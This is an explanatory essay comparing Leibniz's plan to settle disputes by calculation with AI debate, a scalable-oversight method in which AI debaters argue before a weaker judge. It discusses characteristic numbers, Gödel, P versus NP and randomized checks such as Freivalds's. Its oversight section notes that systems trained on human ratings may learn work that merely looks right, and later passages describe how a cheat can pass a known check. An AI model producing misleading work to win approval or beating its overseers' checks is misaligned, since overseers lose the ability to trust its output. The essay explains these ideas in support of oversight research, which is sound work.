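# Leibniz's "let us calculate" and the oversight of AI systems by debate

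## What was Leibniz's proposal, and what is AI debate?

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, believed that people who disagree could one day settle the matter by calculating. He imagined two philosophers in a dispute who would stop arguing, take up their pens, sit down at their abaci, call in a friend if they liked, and say, "Let us calculate." AI debate, proposed in 2018, is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a weaker judge, often a human, decides which is right.

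### Leibniz's plan

Leibniz described the scene more than once, with small differences. An early version is in *The True Method* (translated by Lloyd Strickland, 2021), a short French draft of about 1677. In it, Leibniz says that if someone doubted one of his results, he would answer "Let us calculate, Sir," and the two would soon settle the matter with pen and ink. The famous version, with the philosophers and their abaci, is an untitled note on page 200 of the seventh volume of C. I. Gerhardt's edition of the philosophical writings. The note is undated, and modern datings vary. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) gives 1684 in one place and 1690 in another. The third main version is in *The Art of Discovery* (1685). As quoted on the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, Leibniz wants reasoning to be as tangible as that of the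 mathematicians, so that "we can find our error at a glance" and people in a dispute can simply calculate "to see who is right".

The friend's role in the scene is unclear. Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012 translation), interprets the friend as an arbiter. But Leibniz makes the friend optional, and in a letter of about 1690 he calls the method itself the infallible "judge of controversies". Two people adding the same column of figures don't need a third to rule on the total. In another fragment that Couturat quotes, the contestants, once summoned to calculate, become "conspirators in the truth" whether they want to or not.

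The plan had two parts. One was a notation, the universal characteristic, in which every concept would have a sign that showed how the concept was made up. The signs would stand directly for ideas, not for words or sounds. As Couturat explains, Leibniz granted that chemists and astronomers already had symbols of this kind, but those symbols only represent things, and nobody can reason with them. People can calculate with numerals and the letters of algebra, so Leibniz regarded arithmetic and algebra as existing samples of the characteristic. When his friend Tschirnhaus objected that new notations only make the sciences harder, Leibniz replied in 1678 that one could have said the same to those who replaced Roman numerals with Arabic ones.

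The other part was the calculus ratiocinator, a set of rules for drawing conclusions by manipulating the signs. In one attempt, Leibniz gave each concept a number. An argument written in the notation would become a series of operations on signs, and each operation would either follow the rules or break them.

Leibniz wanted to end the scholastic disputation, the formal argument of the universities, which could run for generations without agreement. He liked to repeat a story about the scholar Casaubon. When someone showed Casaubon a hall at the Sorbonne and remarked that disputations had gone on there for centuries, Casaubon asked what they had concluded. Leibniz blamed much of the failure to agree on the ambiguity of ordinary language, which lets a speaker shift from one meaning to another without anyone noticing, even the speaker. In the new notation each sign would have a single meaning,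 so a fallacy would appear as an error in arithmetic or grammar that any attentive reader could catch.

In the 1677 draft, Leibniz also argued that mathematicians had escaped the trouble because mathematics carries its own test with it. Someone who meets a false theorem can expose the error by calculating with ink and paper, without studying the supposed proof. In physics a test is difficult and expensive, and in metaphysics it would take a miracle. Mathematicians, however, test characters rather than the things those characters represent. Leibniz reasoned that if other subjects had characters as exact as those of arithmetic, they could have easy tests too, similar to casting out nines, the old check on multiplication.

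Both this diagnosis and the claim Leibniz built on it are more modest than the slogan. Calculation would settle matters "insofar as can be done by reasoning, in accordance with the given facts", a proviso that Leibniz says he always adds. In a letter of 1708, he was still limiting the method to matters subject to reasoning. Experience has to supply the facts. Calculation would then derive everything that anyone could derive from them and show which experiments remained to be done. Where the facts were too few for certainty, as they often are in medicine and politics, it would determine what was most probable. So two physicians who disagreed about a diagnosis could use calculation to resolve it if they agreed on the symptoms, but otherwise someone would first have to examine the patient.

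Leibniz was less careful about how long a calculation would take. A calculation can be possible in principle and still take longer than anyone can wait, and *The True Method* (2026), a Computational Complexity blog post on the 1677 draft, says it is unclear whether he took this into account. The post also quotes a sentence near the start of the draft, where Leibniz writes that everyone can judge a demonstration but not everyone can devise one. According to the post, this contains some of the intuition behind the modern problem of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. AI debate addresses cases in which even checking an answer is too hard.

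### Scalable oversight and the 2018 proposal

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their output, which pushes the systems towards whatever people rate highly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks into three kinds by how much they demand of the human. People can demonstrate the first kind, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform the second kind but can recognise when it is done well. For example, anyone can see whether a strangely jointed robot did a backflip, though nobody can easily steer it through one. In the third kind, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, even with an explanation. Ratings of such answers are unreliable, and a system trained on them may learn to produce work that merely looks right.

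This creates the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Definitions vary in emphasis. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a weaker overseer and a stronger system. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) applies the term to the design of training protocols that use the growing abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a more formal definition. It treats people's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI, so the difficulty is finding out whether the AI has reported the function's value honestly.

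Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, proposed finding the truth by having two AI systems debate each other. In the simplest form of their game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater only for winning. The judge's instructions are in ordinary language; one suggested instruction is to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing". Debate is a training method, so a trained system can later answer questions without an opponent. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most of the debates.

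Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend the lie wherever the opponent might attack, while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can recognise. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and agents might learn that strategy through self-play, as Go programs improve by playing against copies of themselves. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Their support for it in 2018 was mostly theoretical, including a proof that under ideal play a judge with limited computing power can settle questions that need far longer computations than it could carry out. Dialogue systems were then too weak for a real debate in natural language, so their one experiment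 had agents argue over images of handwritten digits.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a dispute over software to show how a debate is meant to go. In the example, one AI system, Alice, has written a large and complicated change to a program, and a second system, Bob, reviews it.

1. Bob claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
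2. Alice traces the function through on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob picks out a single step, at which the code calls a library (a package of ready-made code), and denies that the library behaves as Alice has described.
4. Alice points to the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the program, as it actually runs, uses a different version of the library from the one documented.

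The judge can now look up the version number, which takes about a minute and requires no understanding of the change as a whole. An expert might have taken days to review the whole change. But checking the version number can replace that review only if both debaters argued as well as they could. If Bob had overlooked a worse bug in another file, the judge would not have learned about it from the debate.

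The judge also must not decide too soon. In a smaller example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. A judge who decided as soon as they felt sure would have missed the next fact. The debate should end when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. Debaters must also stick to their original answers, so Alice loses if she responds to the case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii.

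In debate experiments, the judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes. Theoretical papers usually call the judge a "verifier", meaning an efficient algorithm that runs the debate by fixed rules and, in the words of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, "needs only a few human judgments" to catch a wrong claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the algorithm as a set of instructions and the human as a source of yes-or-no answers that the algorithm may consult. Part of the judge's work in this model is already close to calculation, and the human does the part that nobody has managed to write down as rules.

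### The comparison

Leibniz's plan and AI debate both replace open-ended argument with a procedure, and both make do with a judge of limited ability. Leibniz's judge checks whether each line of signs follows from the one before it by a rule, which anyone who knows the rules can do without knowing what the signs are about. The judge of a debate weighs claims in ordinary language, which has the ambiguity Leibniz wanted to remove, and has to know or find out something about the world, even if only which version of a library is running. Leibniz's disputants can also redo the calculation themselves, so they don't need the friend, whereas a debate judge cannot redo the work and relies on a rival with a reason to expose its faults. The two plans are most alike when the rules of a game determine the winner. Irving and colleagues observe that the Go program AlphaZero is in effect a debate in which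 the rules of Go replace the human judge. The players answer each other move by move, and at the end even a novice can count the score. Leibniz hoped that metaphysics, morals and medicine could have a scoring rule too, while debate is meant for questions that still lack one.

AI debate resembles Leibniz's proposal but did not develop from it, and no paper on AI debate appears to cite him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find the forerunners of debate in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require: work by Chandra and others in 1981 on arguments between computationally unlimited provers, and by Feige and Kilian in 1997 on an efficient verifier who judges between two such provers. Recent writing on AI that invokes "let us calculate" tends to be about formal proof. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), for instance, cites the phrase in an account of how mathematical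 reasoning became mechanical, and draws from it the point that a checked proof requires no trust. The closest link is *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction*, which appeared a year before AI debate was introduced and proposed using modern logic to extend Leibniz's plan to disputes between people and intelligent machines.

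## How was the calculation to work, and why was it never finished?

Leibniz thought that people make all their concepts out of a limited stock of simple ones, much as they make words out of letters. He called this stock the alphabet of human thoughts. The idea came to him as a boy, and he published a first version at the age of twenty, in *On the Art of Combinations* (1666). A calculation would take four steps:

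1. Analyse each concept into simpler ones until nothing is left to analyse.
2. Give every simple concept its own sign.
3. Write each complex concept by combining the signs of its parts.
4. Find out whether a statement is true by comparing the signs of its terms.

The last step depends on a theory of truth. In drafts of 1679, Leibniz holds that the predicate of a true statement is always "in" its subject. For example, "every man is an animal" is true because the concept of man, a rational animal, contains the concept of animal. With well-made signs, anyone could see this in the sign for man without thinking about men.

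Couturat describes two earlier universal languages, George Dalgarno's of 1661, which sorted concepts into seventeen classes and gave each a letter, and John Wilkins's of 1668, which had forty classes. A word in either language showed where its concept stood in the classification, but nobody could calculate with it. Leibniz wanted signs more like binary numerals. In decimal notation, a pupil has to memorize that three times three is nine. Couturat notes that in binary the signs are enough to prove it, since 11 times 11 is 11 plus 110, which is 1001.

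### Concepts as numbers

In the spring of 1679, Leibniz tried using numbers as the signs. He wrote nine manuscripts on the scheme and published none. Glashoff, in *On Leibniz' Characteristic Numbers* (2002), sorts them into three successive versions.

Leibniz represented concepts as numbers and combined them by multiplication. The encyclopedia article *Precursors of Modern Logic* explains that he supposed a concept breaks down into simple concepts in only one way, just as a whole number breaks down into primes. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "Every man is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, while "Every animal is a man" is false because 2 is not divisible by 6.

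Statements with "some" were harder to handle. Leibniz's first rule was that some A is B whenever one of the two numbers divides the other. But neither 2 (animal) nor 3 (rational) divides the other, so "some animal is rational" would be false, even though men are both. He then tried a looser rule, under which some A is B if A's number can be multiplied by some number to give a multiple of B's number. This means that adding further concepts to A can produce something that contains B. Now "some animal is rational" is true, because 2 × 3 is a multiple of 3.

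Every other statement of that form is also true, because any two numbers have a common multiple. If man is 6 and stone is 5, then 30 is a multiple of both, so "some man is a stone" is true. "No man is a stone" denies this, so it is false whatever numbers one picks. Glashoff concludes that this version is useless as a model of Aristotle's logic. The numbers can't record what a concept rules out, only what it includes.

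Leibniz considered using negative numbers for negated terms, with −2 for non-animal and −3 for non-rational. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so something that was neither an animal nor rational would have the number (−2) × (−3) = 6, the same number as man.

### Pairs of numbers

His solution was to give each concept two numbers. The one marked "+" is the product of the numbers for everything the concept includes, and the one marked "−" is the product of the numbers for everything it excludes. The marks are only labels, and a modern author would write +70 −33 as (70, 33). The two numbers must have no common factor except 1, because a shared factor would mean that the concept both includes and excludes the same thing. In Leibniz's example, animal is +13 −5 and rational is +10 −7, so man is +130 −35. Both 130 and 35 are divisible by 5, so man would be a contradiction. Changing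 rational to +8 −7 makes man +104 −35, which removes the common factor.

The pairs give a test for each of the four kinds of statement in Aristotle's logic. In the table, "share a factor" means "share a factor greater than 1".

| Statement | Test | Example with Leibniz's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Every A is B | B's "+" number divides A's "+" number, and B's "−" number divides A's "−" number | Every wise person (+70 −33) is pious (+10 −3): 70 is 7 × 10, and 33 is 11 × 3 |
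| No A is B | The "+" number of one term and the "−" number of the other share a factor | No pious person (+10 −3) is wretched (+5 −4): 10 and 4 share the factor 2 |
| Some A is B | The test for "no A is B" fails | Some wealthy person (+11 −9) is wretched (+5 −14): 11 and 14 share no factor, and neither do 9 and 5 |
| Some A is not B | The test for "every A is B" fails | Some pious person (+10 −3) is not wealthy (+8 −11): 8 does not divide 10 |

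Leibniz made up the numbers as he went along, so "wretched" has two different pairs in the table. In a related draft, "wise" is +20 −21, and the test still works because 10 divides 20 and 3 divides 21.

Leibniz also made mistakes. Shortly after rejecting +130 −35 as an absurd number for man, he uses it in another example. Elsewhere he says that 10 and 4 have no common divisor, which his modern editors, Roger Ariew and Daniel Garber, call an elementary blunder. These mistakes tend to support his case for the notation, since a reader with no opinion about wealth or piety can find them in seconds.

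### How much of Aristotle's logic the pairs capture

A syllogism is an argument that connects three terms through two premises and a conclusion, each one of the four kinds of statement above. In one of Leibniz's examples, the premises are that all wise people are pious and that some wise people are wealthy, and the conclusion is that some wealthy people are pious. With wise as +70 −33, pious as +10 −3 and wealthy as +8 −11, both premises and the conclusion pass their tests.

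That doesn't yet show that the argument is valid, because the conclusion might be true by luck. Leibniz ran into this when he tried an invalid argument: all pious people are happy, some pious people are not wealthy, so some wealthy people are unhappy. He kept the numbers for pious and wealthy and made happy +5 −1. The conclusion came out true, and he crossed the example out. To show that the argument is invalid, he needed numbers that make the premises true and the conclusion false. Changing wealthy to +15 −1 would have worked. Some pious person is still not wealthy, since 15 does not divide 10, but the conclusion is now false because every wealthy person is happy, since 5 divides 15 and 1 divides 1.

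Elsewhere in the drafts, Leibniz states the right criterion, which is that an argument is valid in virtue of its form if no choice of numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false. In 1951 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, relying on work by his student Jerzy Słupecki, showed that by this criterion the pairs validate all the syllogisms logicians traditionally accept, and no others. Many scholars had thought otherwise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, Couturat judged that Leibniz's logic had largely failed. As late as 1962, a standard history of logic denied that Leibniz ever had a calculus for the whole theory of the syllogism.

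Weiss (2026), in *The Best of All Possible Leibnizian Completeness Theorems*, proves that the criterion can be checked using only the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, rather than infinitely many. No smaller set would do. Only nine ordered pairs of these numbers have no common factor, so three terms allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 assignments. Weiss wrote a short computer program that looked for a counterexample to each of the 256 possible forms of syllogism and found one for all but the 24 traditional forms. Two people who disagree about whether a syllogism is valid can therefore settle the question with a finite calculation.

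### Why Leibniz stopped

The pairs cannot handle terms like "non-pious". Swapping the two numbers, which would make non-pious +3 −10 and non-wise +33 −70, does not work. If every wise person is pious, then everyone who is non-pious must be non-wise, but the test for this fails because 33 does not divide 3. In the last of the 1679 manuscripts, Leibniz tries to rewrite "no man is a stone" as "every man is a non-stone", reaches a division that cannot give a whole number, and breaks off. Glashoff thinks this may be why he gave up the numbers, but admits that this is speculation. Cultural Heritage Language Technologies' *Leibniz, Gottfried Wilhelm*, an entry from a dictionary of scientific biography, says only that the arithmetic became too complex. By about 1686 Leibniz had moved to an algebra that used letters for concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this algebra, with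 one further law added, as equivalent to the algebra of sets named after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole.

Leibniz got a long way with the rules of his calculus but made very little progress on the dictionary, which was needed to settle most of the disputes he hoped to end. The invented numbers can show that a conclusion follows from its premises. To learn whether the premises are true, people would need what he called the true characteristic numbers, which he admitted he could not yet supply. Still, in a preface to the project, he estimated that a few well-chosen people could finish the work in five years and have morals and metaphysics ready in two.

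**Nobody found the simple concepts.** According to the biographical entry, work on the alphabet never got past a few attempts, and Leibniz never proved that any list was complete or that its concepts were simple. The arithmetic depends on their being simple. If the concept numbered 7 turned out to have two parts, every number with 7 as a factor would have to change. Leibniz also could not start with a small area and expand, because, as he says, things are so interconnected that it is extremely hard to find the numbers for a few of them apart from the rest.

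Descartes had raised the underlying problem in 1629, when he wrote that a language of this kind "depends on the true philosophy". Leibniz read the letter and noted on his copy that the language needed only the first principles of the sciences, and would improve as they did. This is a fair reply if people already agree on first principles, but in metaphysics and morals they mostly don't. Law has the further difficulty that nobody can write laws that cover every possible future, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow mentions in his Computational Complexity post on the 1677 draft.

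**Disputes over definitions become disputes over numbers.** Leibniz's example is "every pious person is happy". He says that whoever understands piety will see that it contains true happiness. If happy is +5 −1 and pious is +10 −3, the sentence comes out true, because 5 divides 10 and 1 divides 3. But someone who has met pious people who are unhappy won't accept 10 for pious. They might propose 14, which 5 does not divide, and the sentence then comes out false. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement about piety remains.

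Leibniz partly answered this by arguing, against Hobbes, that people may choose their signs freely but not the relations between them, because those relations have to match the relations between things. Couturat explains that, for Leibniz, every deduction is relative to premises that include definitions, and that no one can choose what follows from them. This is true and helps when a dispute comes from muddled reasoning, but it doesn't help people who disagree about which definition matches the things.

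The numbers also establish less about the world than they appear to. "Some wealthy person is wretched" passes its test because nothing in the concept of wealth excludes wretchedness. This shows only that such a person is possible. Finding out whether one exists takes observation, which Leibniz allows for in his usual proviso about the given facts.

**The scheme could not express relations.** Each of its statements placed one concept inside or outside another. But much reasoning, including nearly all of mathematics, is about relations between things, and often uses "every" and "some" in the same sentence. "Every number has some number larger than it" is true, while "some number is larger than every number" is false. The two sentences differ only in which of those words governs the other, and divisibility cannot express that difference. Leibniz did leave fragments of a theory of quantifiers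 (words like "every" and "some"), but the German logician Gottlob Frege introduced a general notation for them only in 1879.

### What no notation can do

Frege's logic and its successors supplied much of the formal language that Leibniz lacked. In the 1930s, logicians proved that even a perfect language of this kind has limits.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic if it is consistent, includes basic facts about addition and multiplication, and has proofs that a machine could check. His proof begins with a step much like Leibniz's, and Glashoff calls the characteristic numbers its direct predecessor. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a statement about numbers that the system could express. He then constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system contains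 no proof of it. If there were a proof, the sentence would be false, and the system could also prove its negation by checking the first proof arithmetically, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of the sentence, which means that the sentence is true. Adding the sentence as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

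Two people could therefore agree on every definition and axiom, make no mistakes, and still be unable to settle a question about whole numbers using only what they had agreed on.

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is valid. First-order logic is the part of Frege's logic in which "every" and "some" range over individual things, and a statement in it is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical words stand for. In modern terms, Turing showed that for any computer program, one can write a first-order statement that is valid exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure for testing validity could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that for all programs.

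Gödel had shown earlier that every valid first-order statement has a proof. So anyone who goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one for a valid statement. If the statement isn't valid, the search may never end, and in general the searcher can't know when to give up. Two disputants who say "let us calculate" have at most 729 assignments to try for a syllogism, but in first-order logic they may not finish in their lifetimes.

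A routine can still check a formal proof, despite the results of the 1930s, because the proof is a finite list of lines and a clerk or a machine can compare each line with the rules. Proof assistants such as Lean do this. Leibniz was therefore right that people could make demonstrations checkable by routine, but wrong if he thought that a routine could always find a demonstration or establish that none exists.

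### Was Leibniz claiming that P = NP?

If the disputants ask only whether a statement has a proof of at most a thousand signs, the search must end, because there are only finitely many strings of that length or shorter. But with an alphabet of fifty signs, there are 50 to the power of 1,000 strings of exactly a thousand signs, far too many for any computer to try.

Computer scientists study this kind of difficulty by asking how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some of a hundred large numbers add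 up to exactly one billion. Anyone shown the right numbers can check them by adding them up. Without them, the obvious method is to try every selection, and there are about 10 to the power of 30. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P = NP, a computer can also find the answer quickly whenever it can check the evidence quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

In *The True Method*, a page after his remark about judging and devising demonstrations, Leibniz promises that calculating with the new characters will make "the invention of beautiful things quite easy". Fortnow asks whether this amounts to claiming that P = NP. It does, at least for demonstrations of reasonable length, if Leibniz meant that finding a demonstration would become about as quick as checking it.

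More likely, Leibniz never separated the two questions. The calculation he works through in the draft is 1677 times 365, which makes 612,105. The routine for multiplying is quick, and anyone who can check the result can also produce it. He seems to have expected all reasoning to become like that once the notation was good enough. Gödel asked about the general case in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann: how quickly could a machine decide whether a formula has a proof of a given length? He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to the length, or to its square, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

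## What lets a judge check a calculation without being able to do it?

Leibniz wrote that everyone can judge a demonstration but not everyone can devise one. In the translation that accompanies the Computational Complexity post, he explains that people fail to find proofs because they lack the time or the method. They can all judge one because an argument "would not deserve to be called a proof" unless it convinced everyone who considered it carefully.

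This makes the ability to judge a proof part of the definition of a proof, but a reader who has worked through forty pages and remains unconvinced still can't tell whether the argument is bad or they read it carelessly. Leibniz needed a check that didn't depend on how convinced anyone feels. He found one in mathematics, where people can often test an answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

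### Testing an answer on paper

One of his examples is a claim to have found the exact ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. A judge can check the claim against the ratio that Ludolph van Ceulen had already calculated to 35 decimal places. If someone says that the ratio is exactly 22/7, a short division gives 3.1428, while van Ceulen's figure begins 3.1415. The judge needs no geometry and can ignore the supposed proof, but has to trust van Ceulen. This comparison can only refute a claim, since a ratio that matched all 35 decimals might still be wrong at the next one. Wrapping a thread around a real circle would not work as a test, because an error of a thousandth of the diameter would show only on an enormous and extraordinarily precise circle.

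His other example is the multiplication 1,677 × 365 = 612,105. Testing it on things would mean making 365 piles of 1,677 stones and counting them all. Leibniz suggests testing the signs instead, by casting out nines. Merchants of his time could learn this check from a popular French textbook of commercial arithmetic, first published in 1657. Swetz, in *Mathematical Treasure*, points to the page of the 1690 edition that demonstrates it on a multiplication. For Leibniz's example it goes as follows:

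1. Add the digits of each factor until a single digit remains. For 1,677 the sum is 21, which reduces to 3. For 365 it is 14, which reduces to 5.
2. Multiply these two digits and reduce the result. 3 × 5 is 15, which reduces to 6.
3. Reduce the stated answer. The digits of 612,105 add up to 15, which also reduces to 6.
4. Compare the two results. Both are 6, so the answer passes.

The check works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. This is true because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of nine. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so a correct answer always passes.

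Leibniz also mentions doing the calculation again, which catches a momentary lapse but not a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks that 7 × 6 is 44 will get 612,325 both times, whereas casting out nines exposes the error, since 612,325 reduces to 1. Casting out nines also takes much less work when the numbers are long. Long multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million one-digit multiplications, but the check takes only about 4,000 small additions, so a judge who would never get through the multiplication could do the check in an afternoon.

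### Choosing the test after the answer

The false answer 612,150 also passes. It has the same digits as the true answer in a different order, so it too reduces to 6. The two numbers differ by 45, and casting out nines misses every error that is a multiple of nine. If errors were random, about one in nine would get through. Real errors get through more often, because people who copy figures often swap two neighbouring digits, and the check misses every such swap.

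A cheat who knows that the judge will cast out nines can add any multiple of 9, such as 45 or 9,000, to the true answer and be sure of passing.

The judge could divide by 7 instead. Dividing 1,677 by 7 leaves 4 and dividing 365 by 7 leaves 1, so the correct product must leave 4 × 1 = 4. The true answer leaves 4, but 612,150 leaves 0 and fails. As MathWorld points out, though, this check also misses some errors. A cheat who expects a division by 7 can offer 612,112, and one who expects both checks can offer 612,168. If the list of divisors is published, adding more only makes the cheat do a little more arithmetic.

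The check works if the claimant has to state the answer first and the judge then picks the divisor at random, say from the 168 prime numbers below 1,000. A prime misses an error only if it divides the difference between the false answer and the true one. For 612,150 the difference is 45, so only 3 and 5 would miss it. A cheat could look for a difference with more prime factors, but no number below a million has more than seven different ones, because the product of the eight smallest primes is 9,699,690. So any false answer of up to six digits passes with a probability of at most 7 in 168, or 1 in 24. With three independent choices, the probability falls to at most 1 in 13,824. These limits hold even if the cheat knows the method in advance, as long as they don't know which primes the judge will choose.

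*CSE525*, a set of lecture notes on randomised algorithms (Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei, 2013), uses the same idea to compare two distant copies of a database. One side treats its copy as a huge number, divides it by a random prime, and sends only the prime and the remainder. By the formula in the notes, two databases of a billion bits each can be compared by exchanging fewer than a hundred bits, with less than a 2 per cent chance of missing a difference.

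The best-known check of this kind comes from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, who in 1977 found a quick way to test the product of two matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B. With a thousand rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose that someone claims the product is C. The judge flips a coin for each column and then does the following:

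1. Add together the columns of B whose coins came up heads, which gives a single column of numbers.
2. Multiply A by that column.
3. Add together the same columns of C.
4. Accept C if the results of steps 2 and 3 are identical.

A correct product always passes, and a false one passes at most half the time. Suppose C has a wrong entry, and the judge flips the coin for that entry's column last. Before that flip, the two results differ by some amount, possibly zero, in the row with the wrong entry. Tails leaves the difference unchanged, and heads changes it by the size of the error. The difference cannot be zero in both cases, so at least one outcome exposes the false product. Twenty rounds with fresh coin flips reduce the chance of accepting a false product to less than one in a million, and each round takes only a million multiplications and some additions.

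Without random coin flips, the fastest known check takes as long as multiplying the matrices, according to *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that OpenAI released in November 2026, with a version in the proof assistant Lean. According to the proof, multiplying two matrices with n rows takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. Freivalds's check takes about n^2, so finding the product is harder than checking it. Nobody has proved that finding an answer is harder than checking it in general, which is the question of P versus NP.

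Casting out nines misses one error in nine, averaged over all possible errors, but a cheat can pick an error that always passes. A single round of Freivalds's check may miss an error up to half the time, but that limit holds whichever error the cheat picks, because the chance comes from the judge's coin flips. This difference matters much less if nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Mascagni, Ji and Li developed a variant of Freivalds's check for computers prone to soft errors, which are chance faults in the hardware. A judge who worried only about such faults could announce the coin flips in advance, since the faults won't adapt to them, but a judge who worries about deceit has to wait until the answer is fixed.

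Leibniz came close to this kind of check. In a passage that Couturat quotes, Leibniz says he can devise tests like casting out nines for his general calculus, and has already adapted that test to algebra by using ordinary numbers. Suppose someone claims that (a + b)² always equals a² + b². With a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the claim is false. But with a = 1 and b = 0, both sides are 1 and the claim passes. The two sides differ by 2ab, so they agree only when a or b is zero. If the judge picks both numbers at random from 0 to 99, the false claim passes about 2 per cent of the time. The 1677 draft doesn't discuss how to choose the numbers or the divisor, and it covers only people who are mistaken or ignorant, not someone who knows the test and wants to beat it.

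### Checking the steps

Leibniz also wanted people to write out their reasoning so that others could check each step. He was impatient with Descartes's advice to understand everything clearly and proceed from the simple to the complex. He compared it to telling someone crossing a bridge at night to walk in a straight line, and compared his own notation to a parapet on each side of the bridge. In 1675 he wrote to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, that with such a method "we could not err even if we wanted to".

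Leibniz made arithmetic mistakes even when he wrote out the whole calculation. Wolfram's *Dropping In on Gottfried Leibniz* describes a page in the Hanover archive where he worked out a continued fraction, a number expressed as a series of fractions nested inside one another, and got the arithmetic wrong. Some of the sums in the margins of his papers are also wrong. He had a machine built to do arithmetic for him, but he kept adjusting it for more than forty years and struggled to make it work reliably.

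Mathematicians still make slips of this kind in fully written arguments. Maier reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because of a sign error. Nobody had translated those three into a formal language for a computer to check.

Because Leibniz wrote out his steps, Wolfram could see the error three centuries later, when nobody could ask Leibniz what he had meant. Descartes had doubted long demonstrations because they rely on memory, which can deceive. Leibniz answered that writing can take the place of memory. A reader of a written proof needs to keep only a few lines in mind at a time, but somebody still has to read the whole proof.

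Reading a random selection of lines is a poor way to check a proof. If one line in a proof of 10,000 lines is false, a judge who reads 100 lines at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks work well for multiplication because dividing a wrong product by nearly any prime leaves the wrong remainder, but an error in an ordinary proof can be confined to a single line. Around 1990, computer scientists found ways to rewrite a formal proof so that any error spreads through the whole text, and a reader who samples a few places will probably notice it. For a long time, though, the rewritten proofs were so long that producing one would have taken thousands of years. Without such a rewrite, the judge has to read every line or rely on an opponent who has a reason to point out the false one.

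### Six conditions for checking

A judge can check a result they could not have produced if the following conditions hold. Any of these can fail while the others hold.

1. **Both sides settle the notation beforehand.** Casting out nines assumes that everyone reads 365 as a decimal number. People on the internet have argued for years about the value of 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2). It is 9 for those who work from left to right, and 1 for those who multiply by the bracket before dividing. Neither side has made a mistake in arithmetic. If a claimant may choose the convention after hearing the objection, the judge can't refute either answer.

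2. **Both sides agree on the premises.** A diner who disputes a restaurant bill can add it up again and find the total correct. If the dispute is about whether anyone ordered the second bottle of wine, the addition has no bearing on it. Freivalds's check has the same limit, because it will pass a correct product of two matrices even if somebody filled them with the wrong data.

3. **The judge can check each step by itself.** An old trick proof starts from a = b, where neither is zero. It follows that a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². This factorises as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b, and since a = b, this means that 2 = 1. The cancellation looks like ordinary algebra. It is illegitimate only because the opening line makes (a − b) zero, and nobody may divide by zero. A judge who sees that step alone will accept it, unless the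 rules also require the claimant to show there that (a − b) is not zero.

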